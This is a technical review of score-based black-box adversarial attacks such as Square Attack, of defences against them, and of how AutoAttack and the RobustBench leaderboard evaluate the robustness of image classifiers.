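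| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En5RN | 82.39 | 48.81 | 78.61 | 29.8 |
| JEM-0 | 92.82 | 7.19 | 73.12 | 65.9 |
| JEM-1 | 92.31 | 9.15 | 79.25 | 70.1 |
| JEM-10 | 90.99 | 11.69 | 79.32 | 67.6 |

To attack En5RN, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same point for every APGD step. They changed Square Attack to keep a square only if it improved the loss on average over 20 forward passes. Because this took longer, they ran 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000.

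Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise in Square Attack's score comparisons but doesn't remove it. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of 20 scores still has noise of about σ√(2/20) ≈ 0.32σ, which can hide smaller improvements. APGD tolerates errors better because its ℓ∞ step uses only the gradient's signs, and it can still make progress when many of them are wrong.

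Part of the 29.8-point gap comes from the shorter run. In Yatsura and colleagues' tests on deterministic classifiers, Square Attack with the same schedule trailed AutoAttack by about 8 points more at 1,000 queries than at 5,000.

Croce and Hein used a different procedure for the JEM models. They judged that randomness had little influence on JEM-0, so they attacked it without averaging, using five restarts, and reused the same adversarial images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. Noise too weak to disturb a gradient might still have made Square Attack's comparisons unreliable, but this test can't separate that effect from other causes of the gap.

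Randomness can also defeat a white-box attack. FAB returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the classifier can undo the misclassification. JEM-0 kept 66.48% accuracy against FAB.

### Adding noise to each query

Query-based attackers assume that the returned scores belong to exactly the image they submitted, as Byun, Go and Kim pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021). A defender can break that assumption by adding a little random noise to every image before classifying it. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues call their version of this method RND. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues add the noise to values inside the network instead.

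A linear approximation shows how input noise works. Suppose the attacker tests a step of size μ in a random direction u, and the defender adds noise of size ν, in random directions v₁ and v₂, to the two queries. If g is the gradient, the attacker measures a change of

μ g·u + ν g·(v₁ − v₂).

The attacker wants the first term. If u, v₁ and v₂ are all Gaussian, the second term is typically √2 × ν/μ times as large. Qin and colleagues also find that the ratio of ν to μ determines how well the defence works. A defender can't raise ν very far without losing accuracy, while an attacker can raise μ by taking larger steps, or average out the noise over repeated queries.

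*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested RND on a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ε = 0.05 with at most 10,000 queries. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image. With RND, it succeeded on 89.8% at noise level ν = 0.01 and 79.0% at ν = 0.02. The noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 and 3.4 points, respectively.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), multiplies all the scores by a random positive number, redrawn for each query. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change.

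With m drawn between 0.5 and 10, a single low draw can stall an attack. Suppose the current image has a true margin of 4 and m is 0.5, so the attacker sees a margin of 2. A new image with a true margin of 2 is much better, but the attacker will accept it only if its m is below 1, which happens about 5% of the time.

Square Attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 59.9% with this range, and to 43.1% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range lowered it from 100% to 48.5%. The average number of queries per successful attack also fell, from 74 to 14, because most of the remaining successes came before the search stalled. That average alone would make the attack seem more efficient with the defence.

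Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker average k queries of the same image before each comparison, again on the ResNet-18. The table gives Square Attack's success rate.

| k | RND, ν = 0.01 | RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 50.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 97.0% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 72.2% | 70.1% |
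| 100 | 83.7% | 74.1% | 73.2% |

The tests with k up to 10 ran for at most 1,000 iterations. RND's protection had almost disappeared at k = 25. The success rate against RND probably fell at larger k because a fixed budget then allows fewer steps. Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the same paper elsewhere reports 76.1% for RND at 1,000 queries on what appears to be the same network.

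Averaging is also inefficient against RLS, because multiplying all the scores by m doesn't change the DLR loss. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled scores, so a Square Attack that used the DLR loss would get the same values with RLS as without it, from one query per image. They didn't test this attack. If a service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could take their logarithms first, although a very large m might round some probabilities to zero.

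### Reshaping the loss curve

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), or AAA, introduced a defence that changes the scores without using randomness. Its simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each one. A true margin L becomes

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker making progress sees the margin rise and discards the change. The obvious response is to look for higher margins instead, so the AAA-sine version uses a wavy curve that rises in some places and falls in others.

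Two papers from 2026 use nearly the same method to overcome much of AAA-sine's protection. Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack alternately lowers and raises the observed margin, switching direction each time it gets stuck. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary Square Attack.

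Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, made the same change and designed a defence to withstand it. Dashed Line Defense (DLD) gives each interval two branches. If the interval starts at b and the true margin is b + u, the observed margin is one of

- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)u
- lower branch: b + hτ − hu

with τ = 6 and h = 0.3. Narrow alternating bands of u determine which branch applies. A true margin of 3 appears as 3.9 on the upper branch or 0.9 on the lower one. Once an attacker has accepted an image that shows 0.9, every better image in the same interval shows a higher value, so the search is trapped unless one change moves the margin out of the interval.

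Fu and colleagues analyse a version of the defence that chooses the upper branch at random with probability p. They prove that if the true margin starts at τ or above and no single change can shift it by s or more, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ−s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries. For s = 1 and p = 0.5, the bound is about 3%. Square Attack's early changes can shift the margin by much more than 1, and its success rate in practice was much higher than this bound.

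The next table shows the accuracy left after each attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that a standard WideResNet-50 initially classified correctly. All the attacks are versions of Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | RND, ν = 0.01 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
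| Accept a worse image half the time | 36.4% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts worse images often at first and less often later. It lowered DLD's accuracy more than the other attacks did, to 60.9%, which is still the highest worst-case accuracy among these defences. But it is a poor attack that left 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network, so the 60.9% is weak evidence of how DLD would fare against a competent adaptive attacker.

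A much better attack seems possible, because the branches don't overlap in Fu and colleagues' formulas. Lower-branch values are at most hτ above the start of the interval, and upper-branch values are at least that far above it. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore recover the true margin from a single query, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which branch produced an observed margin. For example, an observed margin of 0.9 is below hτ = 1.8, so u = (1.8 − 0.9)/0.3 = 3, and one of 3.9 is above it, so u = (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3. None of the four rules uses this. An attacker who didn't know the settings would have to estimate them, and heavy rounding of the scores would make the recovery less exact.

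### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own gradients to mislead attackers. For each query, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) computes how the scores change with the pixels. It then searches for a nearby set of probabilities that has the same top class but implies a gradient pointing away from the true one. The search adds about 15% to the running time. On average, the returned probabilities differ from the network's original ones by 0.58 in total, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA.

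With 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05, GCD lowered Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%. RND lowered it to 80.5%, RLS to 47.3% and AAA-sine to 43.4%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer, GCD lowered it from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA-sine lowered it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the defended scores. It averaged about 25° to 28° during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images. For very small random steps, an angle of 27° makes about 27/180 = 15% of the keep-or-discard decisions wrong. This seems too little to explain the drop from 99.4% to 30.7%, since a direction 27° off still lowers the true margin. Sudden jumps in the returned scores from one image to the next may also contribute.

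The adaptive tests on ViT-B/16 used k = 10 for both averaging and Pendulum.

| Defence | Square Attack with averaging | Square Attack with Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues take the higher success rate in each row as the worst case, which gives GCD the best result, at 30.1%. But ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against GCD. GCD is deterministic, so averaging ten identical outputs only wastes nine queries. So the tests include no adaptive attack that improves on the ordinary one against GCD, and an attacker who exploited how GCD sets its probabilities might do better.

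### What the gap measures

AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD are designed to leave the predicted class unchanged, so an image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. The true robust accuracy is therefore the same with or without the defence.

Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report PGD results for the defended networks, but their undefended results show how little robustness those networks have. Square Attack broke every image on the undefended ResNet-50, so the true robust accuracy with RLS is zero on those images, even though Square Attack left 51.5% of them correctly classified when RLS used the wider range of m. On the WideResNet-50, the true robust accuracy with DLD is at most 1.6%, compared with 72.3% under ordinary Square Attack. A white-box attacker can ignore the changes to the scores and run PGD on the network underneath.

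RND can change the predicted class, so this argument doesn't apply to it exactly. But Square Attack with averaging succeeded on 97% of the ResNet-18 images, so the defended model should have little robustness to white-box attacks either.

The gap on these networks therefore measures how well the defence hides the information in the scores, not how hard the classifier is to fool. Reporting Square Attack's result as robust accuracy would overstate the networks' robustness.

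Proponents of these defences reply that real attackers often have only the scores. Javeri and colleagues note that many classifiers run behind cloud services, where outsiders can't see the weights, and that some services must return confidence scores. Their defence needs no retraining and doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues add that extra queries cost the attacker money and make the attack easier to detect.

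This is a reasonable case for such defences, but an attacker can ignore the scores and use a decision-based attack, against which RLS has little effect, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. A label-preserving defence can therefore protect a service no better than returning only the label would. It does still give honest users scores, although these are less accurate in some cases. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RLS raised the calibration error, the average mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%, while AAA-sine lowered it to 2.2%.

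Qin and colleagues suggest combining RND with adversarial training. If the weights later leaked, the noise would offer little protection, but the robustness from adversarial training would remain.

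## What does a score-based attack add to AutoAttack and RobustBench?

Square Attack runs last in AutoAttack, and on most adversarially trained classifiers removing it would barely change the result. On nine of the thirteen ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, it broke at most three images, out of 10,000, that all the white-box attacks had missed, but on Xiao's classifier it broke more than 1,000.

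### How AutoAttack combines its four attacks

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE on every test image that the classifier gets right, then runs APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in that order, each only on the images that no earlier attack has broken. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under the strongest of the four alone.

The order of the four attacks doesn't affect how many images AutoAttack breaks in total, apart from the randomness in each run, but it does affect the running time. APGD-CE is the fastest of the four and usually breaks most of the images that can be broken, so the slower attacks run on fewer images. A sequential run therefore doesn't measure how strong the later attacks are on their own.

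Croce and Hein included Square Attack to make AutoAttack more diverse, because some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers and two attacks with similar robust accuracies may break different images. They measured the first problem by the largest gap, on any one classifier, between an attack's robust accuracy and that of the best single attack. This gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and just under 12 for APGD-T. APGD-T's worst failure was on Xiao's classifier, where Square Attack did best.

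Square Attack would also have been a useful check for many defence papers. Run alone, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 17 of the 49 deterministic classifiers, including all nine MNIST classifiers. APGD-T did so for 45.

Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, a copy of the documentation for the attack's code, describes two other versions. AutoAttack+ adds untargeted white-box attacks with five restarts each but still runs Square Attack only once, with 5,000 queries. The version for randomised classifiers uses only two untargeted forms of APGD with averaged gradients. It leaves out Square Attack, so it includes no score-based attack.

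### An upper bound on Square Attack's contribution

Let r₃ be the robust accuracy after the three white-box attacks and r_AA the figure after all four. Square Attack's contribution is r₃ − r_AA. Croce and Hein don't report r₃, but they do report what each attack achieved on the whole test set. Three attacks together break at least as many images as the best of them does alone, so if r_best is the lowest single white-box result,

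Square Attack's contribution = r₃ − r_AA ≤ r_best − r_AA.

The table gives this upper bound for most of the classifiers they tested, in percentage points.

| Classifiers | Number | Range of the bound | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ordinary adversarial training | 13 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, the six with unusually wide gaps to APGD-T | 6 | 0.30 to 2.17 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
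| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.03 to 0.06 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 2 | 0.0 to 0.1 | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 9 | 0.00 to 5.57 | 2.07 |
| Xiao (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 13.84 | – |

The upper bound on Square Attack's contribution is zero for the five ℓ2 classifiers, so it added nothing there. For the ordinary ℓ∞ classifiers, the median upper bound is 0.02 percentage points, or two images.

The larger bounds are harder to interpret because different white-box attacks also break different images. Suppose APGD-T breaks 55 of 100 images, APGD-CE and FAB-T together break five others, and Square Attack breaks one more. APGD-T alone leaves 45 images unbroken and AutoAttack leaves 39, so the bound on Square Attack's contribution is six, although it contributed only one.

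Something like this probably happened on Kim and Wang's classifier, where APGD-T left 35.93% robust accuracy, FAB-T left 35.41% and AutoAttack left 34.22%. APGD-T and FAB-T search in different ways, so they could easily have missed different images, and the published figures don't show how much of the 1.19-point gap between FAB-T and AutoAttack came from Square Attack.

On Xiao's classifier, the upper bound of 13.84 points is close to Square Attack's actual contribution. Croce and colleagues report in the RobustBench paper that the attack lowered the white-box result by more than 10 points.

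On MNIST, Square Attack probably lowers measured robust accuracy by a few points for some classifiers. Jang's classifier has 87.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with about 92% under APGD, even with five restarts. But RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so the dataset on which Square Attack helps most consistently doesn't affect the rankings.

### The log of one AutoAttack run

Running AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence measures exactly what Square Attack adds, because Square Attack runs only on the images that the other three failed to break. A published log records such a run on Peng's 2023 CIFAR-10 classifier, which is one of the strongest on the RobustBench leaderboard and has a clean accuracy of 93.27%. The counts and times below are calculated from the accuracies and running totals in the log.

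| Attack | Images attacked | Images broken | Robust accuracy afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 9,327 | 1,937 | 73.90% | 0.5 hours |
| APGD-T | 7,390 | 282 | 71.08% | 3.5 hours |
| FAB-T | 7,108 | 1 | 71.07% | 6.3 hours |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 71.07% | 13.2 hours |

Square Attack broke none of the 7,107 images it received, although it made about 35.5 million queries and took 56% of the running time. FAB-T ran for 6.3 hours and broke one image. Together, the two attacks took 83% of the running time and changed the result by 0.01 points.

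These counts depend on the order of the attacks. If Square Attack had run first, it would have been credited with many of the images that APGD-T broke in this run. Because it runs last, its count includes only the images that no other attack in the ensemble broke, which is the right measure for deciding whether the ensemble needs it.

### The warning

After the Xiao result, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (about 20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) after the white-box attacks have run. The warning means that the evaluation may be unreliable and that someone should design an attack for that classifier.

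The check is more sensitive than the usual sign of gradient masking, which is a score-based attack beating the white-box attacks outright. Square Attack can be much weaker than APGD-T overall and still trigger the warning by breaking 21 images that APGD-T and the others missed. On eleven of the thirteen ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, the upper bound is below 0.2 points, so the warning could not have appeared.

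Croce and colleagues followed up on Xiao's classifier by running Square Attack with 30 restarts, which more than halved AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy. Even that lower estimate may be far from the true value. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports results on a ResNet-18 with the same kind of activation function and adversarial training. AutoAttack left 5.40% robust accuracy on that network, while an attack based on NES left 0.16%. The strongest attack was again score-based, but it was not Square Attack, the score-based attack in AutoAttack.

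### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- they always give the same output for the same image;
- they don't run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They also say that classifiers with zero gradients would need gradient-free attacks, which don't perform as well as gradient-based ones.

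The leaderboard's rules therefore exclude many of the classifiers on which Square Attack would be most useful, which partly explains why the attack adds little there. It would be a mistake to leave out Square Attack for that reason when testing an unusual defence.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the RobustBench team evaluates independently. The team may temporarily list a classifier without its network if the developers run AutoAttack themselves, but marks the result as unverified.

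### AutoAttack score and best known robust accuracy

RobustBench gives two robust accuracies for each classifier. The first comes from AutoAttack, and the second is the lowest that any attack has achieved, including attacks designed for that classifier. RobustBench ranks classifiers by the second.

An April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard has 99 entries, the newest from 2024. The top entry is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, and its robust accuracy is 73.71% in both robust accuracy columns.

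The two columns differ for 16 entries. For eleven of them, the difference is 0.01 to 0.13 points and comes from adding MultiTargeted, another white-box attack, to AutoAttack. The other five are below.

| Classifier | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a repaired gradient |
| MeanSparse, added to Peng's network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with a repaired gradient |
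| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | an adaptive version of AutoAttack |
| Kang: neural ODE added to Rebuffi's network | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD images made on Rebuffi's network |
| Xiao | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack, plus APGD-CE |

Only the Xiao figure came from a score-based attack. For the others, the attackers changed how they computed or used gradients.

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Peng's network from 71.07% to 72.08%. Attacking with the repaired gradient, the approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against masked defences, lowered this to 68.94%, 2.1 points below the network without MeanSparse. Similarly, AutoAttack put the MeanSparse version of the top-ranked network first on the leaderboard, but the repaired gradient moved it to second place.

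Neither MeanSparse entry carries a warning, so Square Attack must have broken at most about 20 images that the white-box attacks missed. But at least 314 breakable images remained on the Peng version and at least 218 on the other.

Square Attack probably failed to expose the weakness of the unrepaired white-box attacks because it is weak on adversarially trained classifiers. The repaired attack broke about 24% of all test images on the Peng version. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack usually breaks about three quarters as many images as a strong white-box attack. At that rate, it would leave robust accuracy at roughly 75% here, but the unrepaired white-box attacks had already lowered it to about 72%. A white-box attack can therefore be several percentage points too weak before Square Attack finds many images that the white-box attack missed.

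The same estimate for Kang's classifier gives about 71.6% for Square Attack, close to AutoAttack's 71.28%. That classifier does appear to carry a warning. The error there was 7 points, compared with 3 for MeanSparse on Peng's network. Two or three cases can't establish a threshold, and AutoAttack has other automatic checks that could have produced the warning on Kang's classifier. Still, the warning seems more likely to appear for large errors than for the errors of 2 or 3 points that decide the order at the top of the leaderboard.

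Some entries may also lack a warning only because they were never checked. The leaderboard lists the status of 32 of the 99 as "Unknown", probably because they went through AutoAttack before the check existed. Most of these are older classifiers, including Mądry's and Zhang and colleagues' two adversarially trained classifiers with very high clean accuracy.

### Letting a search choose the attacks

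Yao and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's fixed list of attacks with an automated search called Adaptive AutoAttack. The search chooses from eight attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and two score-based attacks, Square Attack and NES. It also chooses the loss, the number of steps and other settings.

The search has two stages:

1. It looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or by approximating the gradients of layers that block them. It tests each change with APGD-CE.
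2. It builds a sequence of attacks, normally three. For each place in the sequence, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images that the earlier attacks failed to break, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate is left.

The easier network serves only to generate images. An image counts as broken only if it also fools the original classifier.

Yao and colleagues ran this search on five classifiers from RobustBench, and every attack it selected was a variation of APGD. The results were within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's, and slightly worse on one classifier. If score-based attacks were important on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, the search should have selected them. This fits the small upper bounds from Croce and Hein's tests, and is a different kind of evidence because the search could have selected Square Attack with better settings than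 AutoAttack uses.

The attacks that the search found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack on these five classifiers. These times exclude the search, which took longer than the attacks themselves. For the most robust of the five, the search took 761 minutes and the resulting attacks took 226, a total of 987 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack.

The search did much better than AutoAttack on less conventional defences. On ten of the 24 defences, it lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did. Several of these gains came from removing or approximating a layer that obscured the gradients, or from using a different loss. One involved Square Attack.

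That defence, by Stutz and colleagues, rejects images on which the classifier isn't confident enough, so a successful attack must produce a confident wrong answer. Robust accuracy, which here counts rejected adversarial images as failed attacks, was 77.64% under AutoAttack. The search chose APGD with a margin-based loss and Square Attack with the DLR loss. Three attacks in sequence lowered robust accuracy to 39.54%, and eight attacks lowered it to 26.87%.

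Gradient-free attacks also strengthened the defence's own evaluation. A version of PGD designed to produce confident mistakes left robust accuracy at 36.9%, and adding black-box attacks lowered it to 31.6%. Square Attack is useful here partly because the attacker needs a different objective, and an attack that needs only scores is easy to adapt. AutoAttack's fixed version doesn't change its objective to suit the defence.

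Yao and colleagues compare their search with Composite Adversarial Attacks, an earlier method that searches for a good sequence of attacks without changing the network or the loss. On adversarially trained classifiers, it improved on AutoAttack by up to 1 point.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it on many classifiers with similar computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool, but newer attacks reportedly meet at least part of that condition.

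*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) introduces an attack that searches outside the allowed perturbation ball and returns to it before the end. The attack reportedly had higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust classifiers, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

Much of the difference between those two ratios probably comes from Square Attack, which uses only forward passes. If the new attack uses about as many forward passes as backward passes, AutoAttack must have used about 2.4 forward passes for every backward pass. Just removing Square Attack from AutoAttack would therefore save a large share of the forward passes, and some of the claimed speed-up comes from skipping a check that AutoAttack performs.

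Scionis and colleagues object more generally to AutoAttack's design. It tests a single ε, which gives only one point on the robustness–perturbation curve, and it doesn't estimate how far its result is from the best that known attacks can achieve. It also uses a fixed amount of computation, so users can't run a smaller version with known accuracy when computing time is short, or use extra time to improve the result.

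They build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks instead. Starting from an empty ensemble, the method repeatedly considers giving more queries to one of the attacks and makes the change with the highest value of

(improvement in the ensemble's score) / (extra queries).

The score is AttackBench's score for single attacks, applied to the whole ensemble. A strong attack may get the maximum of 1,000 queries per image, while one that helps on only a few images may get 100 or 200.

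Scionis and colleagues tested ensembles with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 13 classifiers that they had not used to build the ensembles. Under ℓ2, the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under ℓ1, the ensembles matched or beat it on 8 of 13 with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most leaderboard entries use, they matched or beat it on 10 of 13.

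These comparisons use the score for the whole curve, so they don't show that the new ensembles would find a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack at RobustBench's ε. The limit of 1,000 queries per attack also rules out Square Attack's usual 5,000-query run. That run found nothing on Peng's network, but a run with a fifth as many queries would be a weaker check on a classifier like Xiao's.

The choice of attacks in AutoAttack hardly matters for undefended classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, used PGD and a single-step gradient attack instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the undefended models to below 10% accuracy.
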